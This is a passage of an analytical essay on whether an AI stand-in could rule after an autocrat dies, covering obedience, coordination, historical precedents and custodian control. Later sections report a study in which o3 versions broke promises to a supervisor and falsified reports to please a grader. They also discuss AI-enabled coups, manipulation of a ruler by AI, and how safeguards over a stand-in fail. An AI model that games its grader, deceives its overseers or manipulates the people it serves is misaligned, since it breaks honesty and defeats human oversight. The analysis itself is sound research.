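A small error rate adds up over a long reign. If a stand-in has a probability *p* of matching the ruler on each major decision, independently of the others, the chance that it matches him on all *n* decisions is *p* raised to the power *n*. The table shows this chance for twenty decisions, using illustrative values of *p*.

| Match on each decision | Chance of no departure in twenty | Average number of departures |
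|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 95% | 36% | 1 |
| 85% | 4% | 3 |

A stand-in would need to match him on about 97% of decisions to have an even chance of getting through all twenty.

Real errors would probably not be independent. If the system misjudged how much the ruler feared war, it could be wrong about every military decision and right about everything else. At the same average accuracy, a system with linked errors is more likely to have a perfect record, but its failures would come together, perhaps all in one war.

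A perfect record is also too strict a standard. Park and colleagues' participants repeated only 79.5% of their own survey answers after two weeks, and at that rate a person would have about a 1% chance of answering all of a set of twenty questions the same way twice. The size of the AI's departures from what the ruler would have decided matters more than their number. A ruler might not care if his stand-in appointed a different transport minister, but Stalin would surely have objected to freeing a million prisoners.

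### Testing before and after the ruler dies

The ruler can test the system while he is alive by writing down each decision before he sees the system's answer. To be 95% confident that it matches him at least 95% of the time, he would need 59 matches in a row, because a system with exactly 95% accuracy would manage this only about 5% of the time. If he makes three major decisions a year, the test would take almost twenty years. He could collect minor decisions faster, but they are easier to predict and are weaker evidence of how the system would handle a crisis.

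His staff could instead test the system on past decisions, giving it only the records up to a certain date and asking what he did next. But the underlying language model was probably trained on accounts of what he did next. Peng and colleagues saw signs of this problem in their twins, which strongly tended to accept default options in a classic experiment but not in a new one. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) proposes a way to reduce the problem when predicting judges' rulings. The model receives the facts, the legal question and a profile built from the judge's past opinions, but not the judge's name. It would be hard to disguise a famous war by withholding the ruler's name.

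After a ruler dies, there are no new decisions of his to compare with the AI's. If the AI orders a retreat, nobody can show that he would have fought on. Officials can see whether the retreat turned out well, but the outcome doesn't show whether he would have ordered it, since he made mistakes too. People can therefore call the order his will or a malfunction, depending on whether they like it.

### Which year's ruler to copy

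People change their minds, so a faithful copy has to represent the ruler at a particular time. The makers of the Karunanidhi videos chose to show him as he had looked in the 1990s, and the builders of a stand-in would have to make a similar choice about the ruler's opinions. Mao took decades to change his mind about practice and doctrine, but Lenin changed his about private trade much faster. During the civil war, his government seized grain from the peasants and tried to suppress private trade. In March 1921, facing peasant revolts and a naval mutiny, he replaced the seizures with a tax, and private trade soon returned. A model built from Lenin's writings up to 1920 would probably have decided against this change.

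The ruler may have been ill when he formed his last opinions, so they may not be the best ones for an AI stand-in to copy. While still healthy, he could choose the year from which it should take his opinions. The stand-in would then, at best, decide as he would have in that year if he had known today's facts. Had he lived, he would have learned from the years in between and might have changed his mind again.

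### Resets and votes among copies

A stand-in could also change after it starts work, because a system that helps run a state has to keep learning. According to Forethought's report on lock-in, new facts could shift the system's goals if those goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as people's seem to be. The meaning of a goal can also shift. An instruction to protect "the working class", for instance, would be hard to apply once machines did most of the work.

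The Forethought report proposes restarting an unchanged copy for hard decisions, having less experienced systems supervise the ones that have learned more, and retesting systems regularly. If drift is random, an institution could also ask many slightly different copies and follow the majority. For example, if each copy independently gave the wrong answer 15% of the time, a majority of eleven copies would be wrong only about 0.3% of the time.

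But copies of one model share its faults, and voting cannot correct a mistake that every copy makes. If 12 of those 15 percentage points came from gaps in the ruler's archive or tendencies of the underlying language model, voting could remove only the other three. The result would match the ruler's decision 88% of the time instead of 85%, and the chance of matching twenty decisions in a row would rise from 4% to about 8%.

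Resets and votes would therefore probably keep the stand-in much as it was on the day the ruler died, without making it any more like him. But a fresh copy has no record of the promises the stand-in has made to allies or generals since his death, so someone has to brief it on them, and the briefing grows longer every year. The briefing also gives the custodian a way to tamper with the stand-in's decisions. Replacing the underlying language model could also change the stand-in, since a newer model may interpret the same archive differently. A regime that wanted to avoid this would have to keep running the old model, even as its rivals moved to better systems.

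A further difficulty with emulating a ruler's brain is that copies of it could come into conflict. As the Forethought report points out, people's goals are partly selfish, so each copy might seek its own happiness.

### How far away a human brain emulation is

In 2024 an international team published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out how the cells behave, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* found that nobody had recorded the activity of any organism's whole brain at the level of single neurons. According to the report, faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, are increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most.

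Brain simulations have included far more neurons than brain maps have. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai described a simulation with 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has. Its connections came from brain scans, which are far too coarse to show how individual cells connect, so it did not reproduce anyone's memories or opinions. In 2025, the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese partners announced a more detailed simulation of a mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons, but it did not copy the brain of any particular mouse.

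Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million. Having people correct the computer's tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. At the same rate, correcting the tracing of a human brain would cost roughly $9 trillion to $26 trillion, so it is feasible only if AI does nearly all of the correction.

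Human brain emulation could arrive sooner than the field's current size suggests. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, and AI that could do scientific research would add enormously to that workforce. Without such a speed-up, scientists think a human emulation is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. An elderly ruler would therefore probably need to have his brain preserved and rely on whoever governed decades later to emulate it.

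## Judging whether elites and security forces would obey an AI stand-in

Even an AI stand-in that copied the ruler perfectly would need people to carry out its orders. If it dismissed a general, soldiers would have to remove him, officials would have to stop his pay and another officer would have to take over his troops. Each of them would try to guess what the others were going to do, because whether they obeyed or refused, they would be in danger if everyone else did the opposite.

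### An officer's choice

Suppose an officer must either obey the stand-in or defect to a rival. The table gives illustrative values for how well each choice turns out for him.

| | The stand-in holds | The stand-in falls |
|---|---|---|
| He obeys | 1 | −4 |
| He defects | −5 | 2 |

If *q* is the chance that the stand-in holds, obeying is worth *q* − 4(1 − *q*), or 5*q* − 4, on average. Defecting is worth −5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 − 7*q*. Obeying is better only if *q* is more than one half. The officer's opinion of the stand-in doesn't affect this calculation, so he should obey even one he thinks is ridiculous if he expects it to hold.

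Each officer has to guess whether the regime will hold, which depends on what the other officers guess. This is a *coordination problem*, in which each person does best by doing what most others do. It has two stable outcomes, in which either nearly everyone obeys or nearly everyone defects.

Small changes in what officers expect of one another can decide whether they obey or defect. A stand-in might need at least 60 of 100 equally strong commanders to obey it in order to hold power. If an officer thinks each commander has a 65% chance of obeying, independently of the others, he will put the stand-in's chance of holding power at about 88% and obey. If he thinks each has a 55% chance, he will put it at about 18% and defect. Real commanders also copy one another, so the first few to declare themselves have far more influence than their troops alone would give them.

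The payoffs matter too, and a ruler's death changes them.

| Change to the payoffs | Chance of holding needed for him to obey |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The stand-in can barely punish defectors (−1 instead of −5) | 75% |
| It triples the reward for loyalty (3 instead of 1) | 43% |
| It does both | 60% |
| Its rivals promise to forgive those who obeyed it (0 instead of −4) | 25% |

With these numbers, tripling officers' rewards could not make up for their not fearing the stand-in. A rival who promises an amnesty makes it safer for officers to stay with the stand-in until the outcome is clear, so he may prefer to threaten anyone who hesitates.

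Real officers seem to reason in much the same way. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coups in Ghana for *Seizing Power* (2014), partly by interviewing participants. He found that officers mostly tried to join the side they expected to win, because they wanted to avoid a war within the army. Plotters therefore try to capture the radio station early and announce that they have already won.

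### Why officers might settle on a machine

People can often coordinate without communicating if one option stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people in Connecticut where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if they couldn't communicate with that person. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Such an option is called a *focal point*. People choose it because they expect others to choose it, even if it has no other advantage.

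In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, the economist Myerson (2008) uses focal points to explain why rulers have any power. He imagines an island where two peasants often arrive at the same ripe field. If both claim the harvest, they fight and both lose. If a recognised leader names one of them, the other does better to give way, since he expects the first to claim it. The leader needs no soldiers to settle these disputes, as long as everyone believes he is the one who settles them.

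A leader can serve as a focal point without being capable. Myerson cites the Roman historian Tacitus, who reported that German warriors would serve a boy if he had inherited his position. An AI stand-in might also serve as a focal point, especially if the ruler had announced it years earlier, written it into the constitution and made his officers swear an oath to it. The officers could then unite behind it within hours of his death, while supporters of the possible human successors were still working out how much backing each had.

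Spain's failed coup of February 1981 shows how quickly a focal point can settle a crisis. Civil Guards stormed the parliament in Madrid, and General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. The plotters let other officers believe that King Juan Carlos supported the coup. The king telephoned the regional commanders, and shortly after one in the morning he appeared on television in uniform to condemn it. The coup was over by the next afternoon. Commanders who had been waiting now knew where the king stood and that their colleagues had seen the same broadcast.

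Officers could disobey an AI stand-in more easily than they could disobey King Juan Carlos during Spain's 1981 coup attempt. Juan Carlos could speak to men who knew him, and nobody could plausibly say that he was mistaken about his own wishes. An officer who wanted to disobey a stand-in could say that hackers had altered it, that its handlers had written the order or that the software had malfunctioned. A digital signature could prove that the order came from the right computer, but not that the dead ruler would have given it. The officer would not have to believe his excuse, as long as his colleagues could use it too.

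A rival who obtained the ruler's archive could also build a second stand-in that gave the opposite orders. Russia had a similar problem with human impostors in the early seventeenth century, when three men in turn claimed to be Dmitry, the dead son of Ivan the Terrible. The first took the throne in 1605.

### Who could enforce a dead ruler's promises

Officers also need to believe that the stand-in will reward them after the crisis. Myerson mainly asks why a leader's supporters would believe this. In his model, a leader needs captains to defeat challengers and pays them from the income of the territory he rules. Once he has won, he does not need them until the next challenger arrives, so he is tempted to keep the money. Captains who foresee this will not fight for him.

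In Myerson's numerical example, the territory yields an income of 90 a year and a challenger appears about once every five years. When every contender can make believable promises, each recruits 30 captains and pays them 2.5 apiece, which leaves the leader 15. But a leader who stopped paying everyone after his victory could keep the whole 90 until the next challenger defeated him. That would have a present value of 360, compared with at most about 109 if he kept paying his captains. So he will cheat if the only penalty is that they refuse to fight for him next time.

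Myerson concludes that a leader needs a *strong court*, a group of supporters who find out when the leader has cheated any one of them and can jointly remove him at once. The leader then gains nothing by cheating, so his supporters can trust him. Leaders do better if they submit to such a court, because without one they could not recruit anyone against rivals who had one.

Nobody can remove a dead ruler, so his officers would need some way to punish the stand-in, or the people running it, for breaking promises. They could have the right to switch it off by a joint vote. This would make its promises more believable, but the officers could also threaten to use that right unless it changed its policies. A ruler who wanted to bind his successors would therefore have to choose between a stand-in his officers could trust and one they could not control.

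An AI stand-in has one advantage over Myerson's leader. It has no use for the money a leader could keep by not paying his captains, and its designers could give it a fixed rule to pay them. But a person with access to the system could change the rule, and the captains would need to find out quickly. Myerson's court works because its members talk to one another. An AI that spoke with each captain privately could promise the same post to five of them. It would be easier to trust if it made its promises in front of all the captains and let them see the payroll.

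A seat on a council might not reassure elites either. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain an autocrat only when they give other elites access to the state, which strengthens possible challengers. By that reasoning, a general who only hears the stand-in's decisions read aloud has much less protection against a broken promise than one who runs the defence ministry.

Stalin and Ivan the Terrible ruled for decades while terrorising their courtiers. Myerson treats such cases as exceptions, in which an established tyrant spreads so much suspicion that nobody can organise against him. An AI stand-in might inherit the ruler's informers and phone taps and survive the same way for a time. But it would be most vulnerable when it needed volunteers against a serious challenger, and a ruler's death is likely to bring challengers forward.

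Officials can also accept an order and then carry it out slowly or badly, an option the two-way choice leaves out. A regime could fail this way without anyone openly rebelling. In a model by the political scientists Dragu and Polborn, officials ordered to violate people's rights put less effort into carrying out the orders if they could be punished once the ruler loses power, and he may do better to stay within the law. Like the officers, these officials face a coordination problem, because what each of them does depends on what they expect the others to do. They would have even more reason to hold back if they doubted that the stand-in's orders were legal.

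### Replacing soldiers with machines

If the stand-in commanded armed machines, fewer people would have to obey it. Until now, anyone who wanted to take or keep power by force has needed many others to cooperate, and sometimes they have refused. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, for example, officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI capable of replacing soldiers and officials would remove this check, especially if it were loyal to one person and not to the law. The paper is mainly about living people who might use AI to seize power.

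Suppose an AI stand-in needs the obedience of units holding 60% of a country's coercive power to survive. If machines supply half of the country's coercive power and all of them obey, the stand-in needs only 10 of the 50 percentage points held by human forces. That is 20% of the human forces, compared with 60% if there were no machines. If machines supply *a*% of the power, the share of human forces needed is (60 − *a*)/(100 − *a*).

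| Share of coercive power that is automated and loyal | Share of human forces that must obey |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 60% or more | None |

Automation would also change what officers expect of one another. Suppose loyal machines replace 50 of the 100 commanders in the earlier example, and an officer thinks each of the 50 remaining human commanders has only a 30% chance of obeying. The stand-in needs only ten of them to obey, so it has about a 96% chance of staying in power, and he should obey too. If all 100 commanders were human and each had the same 30% chance of obeying, it would almost certainly fall.

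But the machines may not obey the stand-in. If they take orders from whoever has the access codes, and that person joins a rival, the stand-in immediately loses half the country's coercive power and could not reach 60% even if every human soldier obeyed. The AI is also hard to control reliably. Forethought's report on lock-in acknowledges that people currently know less about how to predict and control advanced AI than about how to predict and control other people. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because he could not easily use humans to control it at the same time. A living ruler might still notice a fault in the AI and correct it.

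No army is close to being half automated in this sense. Drones can attack a barracks, but people still maintain and supply them and guard the ministries, and any of those people could refuse. The automated share of the whole army may be the wrong measure, though, because a few units near the capital have decided many coups, and a ruler could automate his palace guard long before the rest of his army.

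### When insiders would probably agree to obey

Most insiders want to keep their posts, which helps explain why regimes usually survive a ruler's death. An AI stand-in that confirmed everyone in office on the first day would make this easy. If it also controlled the central bank and the weapons depots, it could keep paying the officers who accepted it and cut off those who did not. Iran's officials have kept accepting written orders from their unseen leader, although they presumably believe he is alive.

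A general with troops near the capital could offer his colleagues the same guarantee, and he could also frighten them. They would know him and could judge whether he usually kept his word. The stand-in would therefore do best where no rival had a large personal following and the insiders had already more or less agreed to share power. But those regimes are also the most likely to manage an ordinary succession. A badly divided regime needs much more help, but its officers would probably split over the AI as they would over a human heir.

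A ruler could try to build a habit of obedience by letting the system issue some of his orders while he was alive. Officers would get practice in following its instructions, and each would see the others following them too. But they would know that he could punish them for disobeying, so their obedience would be weak evidence of how they would behave after his death.

### Experiments on obeying machines

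No experiment seems to have made soldiers or officials choose between a machine and a human rival for power. Psychologists have tested obedience to machines on a much smaller scale, with mixed results. Cormier and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, asked people to rename computer files for up to 80 minutes. When participants wanted to stop, either a man or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue. 86% of those urged by the man continued to the end, compared with 46% of those urged by the robot, but the study had fewer than 30 participants.

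Other studies found much more obedience. In *Obedience to Robot*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) used a robot as the experimenter in a version of Stanley Milgram's 1960s study, in which participants believe they are giving another person electric shocks. About 90% pressed every switch the robot told them to, roughly as many as obey a human in that version. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) staged a fire alarm with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed a robot towards an unfamiliar exit and ignored the door they had come in by, although the robot had just guided half of them badly.

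An AI stand-in facing a revolt would have to order people to do things they thought were wrong. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,701 participants, in which people were less willing to follow an unethical instruction when it came from an AI than when it came from a human.

All these participants knew that a university or an employer stood behind the machine, and no rival was telling them to disobey. Two of Milgram's variations, which used only human experimenters, come closer to the conditions of a succession. In one, the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone. The share who obeyed to the end fell from 65% to about 20%, and some falsely told him that they were raising the voltage. In the other, two experimenters gave contradictory orders. Nobody went on to the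 end, and almost all the participants stopped as soon as the two men disagreed. Later researchers have questioned whether Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real, but that doubt applies to all the versions, so it does not easily explain the differences between them.

### A minister in Albania and a party leader in Japan

Two political bodies have announced that they were giving an office to an AI. The better-known case is Albania's Diella, which began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's public services website. The National Agency for the Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a minister and said it would keep corruption out of public tenders.

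Diella's legal authority was doubtful from the start. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* notes that the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens, and that observers regarded the appointment as symbolic. Tirana Times reported that the president's decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella, so an official who received an instruction from Diella would have known to ask Rama about it.

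Reports conflict about what Diella has done since. A December 2025 analysis from the German Council on Foreign Relations credited it with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, according to an American press report reposted by Charter97. But in August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* still described its work on tenders as something Rama said would happen eventually, which is hard to reconcile with Diella already deciding who won contracts.

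In December 2025 the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella were put under house arrest on suspicion of manipulating public tenders, according to Tirana Times (2025). Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, has sued the government. She told DW that she had agreed to let a chatbot use them for a year and that nobody had told her about the minister. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that Diella completed its first year in office amid these disputes. Rama was still promoting it at the UN General Assembly on 25 September 2026, though he called it an "instrument" of artificial intelligence, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

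Japan's Path to Rebirth party turned to AI after its founder left, so its case is slightly more like a succession. Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor, launched the party in January 2025. All 42 of its candidates lost in that June's Tokyo assembly election, and all ten lost in July's upper house election, according to Tokyo Weekender. Ishimaru then quit. According to Lau and Asada's CNN article *AI have a dream?*, Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student, won the contest to replace him and then announced that the real leader would be an AI represented by a penguin.

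The penguin would decide matters such as how to share the party's resources among its members but would not direct their political activities, according to TRT World. Okumura remained the nominal leader, and TheBlaze's *Here's how a penguin avatar will be the new leader* quotes the reason: "Legally, the representative must be a natural person." When he announced the plan in September 2025, he had not decided how or when the AI would start work, according to Jamaica Observer's *Japan political party to install AI leader* (2025). As of late 2026, there seem to be no published accounts of it making a decision that the members had to accept.

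Neither case required anyone to take a risk for the machine. Albania's officials could defer to Rama, who could dismiss them, and members of a party with no seats could ignore the penguin without consequences. A living person was also legally responsible for each system. A dead ruler's stand-in would probably need such a person too, and the ruler's officers might soon decide to obey that person instead.

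## Identifying who controls a dead ruler's AI stand-in

An officer who obeys an AI stand-in is also obeying whoever runs it. Controlling the stand-in can therefore bring power, but it does not guarantee the succession. Stalin, Hua Guofeng and Kim Jong Il all gained power by speaking for a dead leader who could not contradict them. In 44 BC, Mark Antony also became powerful for a while by governing Rome partly through the dead Julius Caesar's notes, but Octavian became Caesar's successor.

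### Antony and Caesar's papers

Julius Caesar left much unfinished business when a group of senators stabbed him to death on 15 March 44 BC. That night Antony, one of Rome's two consuls, or chief magistrates, obtained documents from Caesar's widow, Calpurnia. According to Butler's *Young Cicero Reading*, they were mostly Caesar's *commentarii*, the notebooks in which a magistrate recorded his official work.

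Two days after Caesar's murder, the Senate confirmed his acts. Armed veterans to whom he had given or promised land surrounded the meeting. Even his killers had something to lose if those acts were annulled, since Brutus and Cassius owed their current offices to him. Soon afterwards the Senate decreed that nobody should post an unpublished decree of Caesar's until the consuls and an advisory council had reviewed it. The consuls put off the full review until June but kept submitting selected documents to the Senate. The Dickinson College Commentaries note that this left plenty of room for forgery.

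Most of the accusations come from the senator Cicero, who had welcomed the murder. On 19 April he complained to his friend Atticus that Caesar's notes, promises and plans now had more force than if Caesar were alive. Three days later he wrote that Antony had taken a huge bribe to post a law, supposedly Caesar's, that made the Sicilians Roman citizens. Cicero's *Letters to Atticus* (1918 translation) also record that Antony asked him to accept the recall of an exile on the basis of Caesar's notes. Cicero thought the notes were forged but agreed, because Antony would have gone ahead anyway.

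Later that year Cicero set out his evidence in the second of his *Philippicae*, the speeches against Antony. One decree restored territory to Deiotarus, a king in Asia Minor whom Caesar had disliked and punished, and the king's envoys had signed a bond for ten million sesterces to get it. Another freed Crete from Roman rule once Brutus's governorship ended, although Brutus had no connection with Crete until after Caesar's death. Cicero adds that Antony owed forty million sesterces on 15 March and nothing by 1 April. Plutarch's *Antony* (1920 translation) records that Romans jokingly called the men who owed their positions to these papers *Charonitae*, after the ferryman of the dead.

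Cicero was Antony's enemy and sometimes misled his audience. *The senate, Mark Antony, and Caesar's legislative legacy* (Ramsey, 1994) argues that Cicero made the Senate's rule about reviewing the papers sound like a complete ban on publishing them. In early May Cicero wrote of exiles coming home, though he probably knew of only one proposed recall. Ramsey concludes that Antony was more moderate in the first months than historians usually suppose. The Greek historian Appian, writing about two centuries later, went further and said that Antony had done almost nothing on his own account and had just followed Caesar's memoranda. The translator of Appian's *Civil Wars* calls this "very far from the truth". The Crete decree is hard to explain unless someone forged it or Cicero misreported it.

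Antony did not need to forge anything to profit from the papers. Atticus had paid a fine for the town of Buthrotum, in modern Albania, and in return Caesar had agreed not to settle colonists there. Prominent Romans, including Cicero, had witnessed and sealed the agreement, but Caesar had not announced it. After his death, the only written proof was in Antony's hands, so Atticus and Cicero had to stay on good terms with him. The consuls settled the case in June, with the advice of a council. (Cicero later asked in public what council Antony had ever consulted.)

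Antony's rivals eventually stopped arguing about what Caesar had written. Caesar's will had made his great-nephew Octavian his heir and adopted son, and by late April Octavian's followers were calling him Caesar. Antony had Caesar's notebooks, and both men wanted money and veterans. In 43 BC, after armies loyal to the Senate had defeated Antony, the Senate appointed ten men to investigate his time as consul. They ordered everyone who had received anything from him to declare it in writing. Then Antony joined forces with another general, Lepidus, and people in Rome tore down the ten men's notices. The Senate had also annulled Antony's law on juries, but it was "almost certainly reinstated" after he returned to power that year alongside Octavian and Lepidus, according to *Mark Antony's Judiciary Reform and its Revival under the Triumvirs* (Ramsey, 2010).

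Octavian defeated Antony at Actium in 31 BC and became Rome's first emperor. Caesar's papers had brought Antony money, allies and about a year in which opposing him meant opposing Caesar's wishes. They could not protect him from a rival who had soldiers and his own claim to Caesar's authority. A custodian of an AI stand-in would probably gain the same advantages at first but later be vulnerable to the same kind of rival.

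### Seven places to take control

Antony held the records and decided which to publish. An AI stand-in would have more points at which somebody could influence its decisions.

| Point of control | What its holder can do |
|---|---|
| The ruler's records | Add, remove or reweight the material from which the system learns his views |
| Standing instructions | Change which of his aims comes first, or add a rule such as deferring to a certain ministry |
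| News and briefings | Get a faithful decision about a situation that does not exist |
| Questions | Choose which matters reach the system, when, and with what options |
| Updates | Retrain or replace the system so that it decides differently from then on |
| Hardware | Switch it off, shut others out, or run a private copy |
| Publication | Delay, suppress or rewrite its answers |

Different people might control the information a dead ruler's AI stand-in receives and the way it is trained. An intelligence chief who wrote its daily briefings could steer it without touching the computer, while an engineer who could retrain it might not know which generals to favour. The custodian could therefore be a group whose members depend on one another or are fighting over the system.

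Controlling the stand-in through publication takes the least skill, because whoever releases its answers to the public can lie about them. But an engineer who keeps a copy of the real answer can expose the lie. Someone who chooses the questions instead is less likely to be caught, because every published answer is genuine.

### Getting the answer you want from an honest machine

Suppose foreign troops kill several soldiers in a border clash, and the stand-in, judging as the dead ruler would have, ranks four responses from best to worst: secret talks, a blockade, an air strike, and giving up the disputed land. The official who questions it wants an air strike, so he asks only whether the country should bomb the enemy's bases or surrender the land. The stand-in chooses to bomb. The official publishes the question and answer in full, and nobody can fault either. An official who wanted a blockade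 could have got that answer just as honestly by leaving out the talks.

He could also ask repeatedly in private. If the system recommended an air strike 15% of the time even when given all four options, depending on how he worded the facts, he would have an 80% chance of getting that answer at least once in ten independent attempts. He could then publish only that exchange.

A partial remedy is to ask the stand-in an open question, such as what the country should do about the clash, and let it request more information. The regime could also publish every question with a serial number, so that a gap in the numbers would show that an answer had been discarded. The official can still choose not to ask about the clash, however, and he may control the information that the stand-in requests.

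### Safeguards and how they fail

A digital signature on each order would stop an official from inventing an order or changing its wording, but not from withholding it. The Buthrotum agreement was useless until the consuls agreed to honour it, even though it carried the seals of some of the most respected men in Rome. If someone stole or copied the signing key, signatures would be worse than none, because people would trust the forgeries.

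Dividing control of the stand-in among several people makes it harder for one of them to take over, but easier for a few of them to block changes. Suppose retraining the stand-in requires approval from a set number of its five *key-holders*, each of whom has part of the access code. Suppose also that each has a 20% chance of being willing to join a plot and, when the system needs a legitimate repair, a 20% chance of refusing to approve it. If they decide independently, the risks are as follows.

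| Approvals needed | Chance that plotters can retrain it | Chance that refusals block a repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

Requiring three approvals is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the key-holders would not decide independently. The ruler would choose them from his own circle, so they would know one another and could divide the proceeds. A general could also arrest all three more quickly than he could bribe them. Rome had a two-man version of this safeguard, since Antony had to share the review of Caesar's papers with the other consul, Dolabella. Cicero at first hoped that Dolabella would keep Antony in check. But by late April Antony was planning to request long provincial commands for them both, and by early May Cicero was accusing Dolabella of embezzling public money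 with help from Caesar's former secretary.

If every general and party official had a copy of the stand-in, they could ask it their own questions, and a custodian could no longer control which options were put to it. But a faithful copy would reveal what the ruler thought of his generals and where he would have backed down, and foreign governments would soon obtain one and practise negotiating with it. The regime would therefore probably release a version without the secret records. Whenever that version gave a different answer from the official one, the custodian could say, perhaps truthfully, that the secret records explained the difference.

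Two factions could each keep a full copy and act only when both copies agreed. Even without tampering, the copies would sometimes disagree, because each faction would brief its own copy separately. If each copy independently gave the dead ruler's answer to 95% of yes-or-no questions, they would disagree on 9.5% of them. Each faction could then accuse the other of tampering. Someone would have to break the tie, and the officers would soon take their cues from that person instead of the machines. A third copy could settle disagreements by majority vote, but the factions would fight over who ran it.

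### When the stand-in is the one in control

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that autocrats should worry about the AI itself. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he told Gardels that subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while none fell to a democratic revolution. In his view, an autocrat who brings a powerful AI into his government acquires a subordinate he cannot control. Since all power runs through the autocrat, whoever controls him controls the country. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari says an AI in a dictatorship would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual", whereas one that had learned to manipulate the US president would still face Congress, the courts, state governors and the press.

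Harari writes about living autocrats. A stand-in would already hold the ruler's office, so the people it might manipulate are its custodians, who are few and afraid of one another. The trick with the border question also works in reverse. If a custodian relies on the system to draft his options, it can steer the outcome even when he chooses freely among them. However, Harari's argument does not establish what aims an AI would pursue with such power, and a system with no aims of its own would have no reason to manipulate anybody.

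One experiment suggests that training can give a model an aim that nobody intended. Many AI models learn by trial and error, while an automated *grader* scores their answers. A model trained this way may come to aim for what its developers want, or only for what the grader rewards, and its behaviour looks the same as long as the two coincide. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell these aims apart. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty. They trained the other on documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty,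 while the leaders demanded that the task be finished at all costs.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version responded much more to what it believed the grader wanted, even when the company's leaders wanted something else. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. In 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions also followed the grader's supposed taste in coding style more closely. Conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leaders, changed their behaviour much less.

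If a ruler scores his AI stand-in's answers while he is alive, it might learn to decide as he would, or it might learn to give whatever answers its scorer favors. His tests could not distinguish the two, because he is the scorer. If the custodian takes over the scoring after the ruler dies, a stand-in that had learned to follow its scorer would start serving the custodian without anyone reprogramming it. If nobody scored it, nobody could be sure whose preferences it would follow.

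The study covers one training run of one model, and mostly short programming tasks, so it does not show that a stand-in would behave this way. But it found that documents can change whose wishes a model follows. For the coding-style tests, Højmark and colleagues used about 4,600 invented memos, articles and other texts for each authority, none of which told the model how to behave. A custodian could do much the same with forged minutes in which the dead ruler praised him.

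### Why custodians might be weak

A stand-in could be too capable, too well guarded and too widely copied for any custodian to control. It could notice that a briefing contradicted other reports and ask for the originals, or object that a question about the border left out obvious alternatives. If copies ran in every regional command, capturing the one in the palace would achieve little. Other AI systems could also check each copy for changes. Forethought, in its report on lock-in, expects advanced AI to make this kind of protection possible.

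Some evidence supports this view. When Højmark and colleagues told models what the grader wanted, some of them recognised the statement as a test or a trap and ignored it. That is partly why the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead, though they are unsure whether even this will work on more capable models. Control over updates should therefore stay useful for longer than crude lies in a briefing, which may stop working quite soon.

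But a stand-in that can spot a trap can also reject accurate news of a defeat because it suspects a plot. That would be very dangerous, and protection against custodians would also stop them from correcting it. Somebody also has to install the safeguards and make the copies, and the best time to tamper with the system is before that happens, perhaps while the ruler is too ill to notice. Strong protection would then preserve whatever the custodians had already done.

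The custodian's power also depends on people who have no access to the system. Antony could issue Caesar's decrees because thousands of veterans and officials, including some of Caesar's killers, wanted those decrees to stand. If a stand-in's rulings protected many people's jobs and property, those people would resist a custodian who manipulated it too obviously for his own benefit, though they might tolerate a good deal of manipulation if he left their jobs and property alone.

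### Signs of who is really in charge

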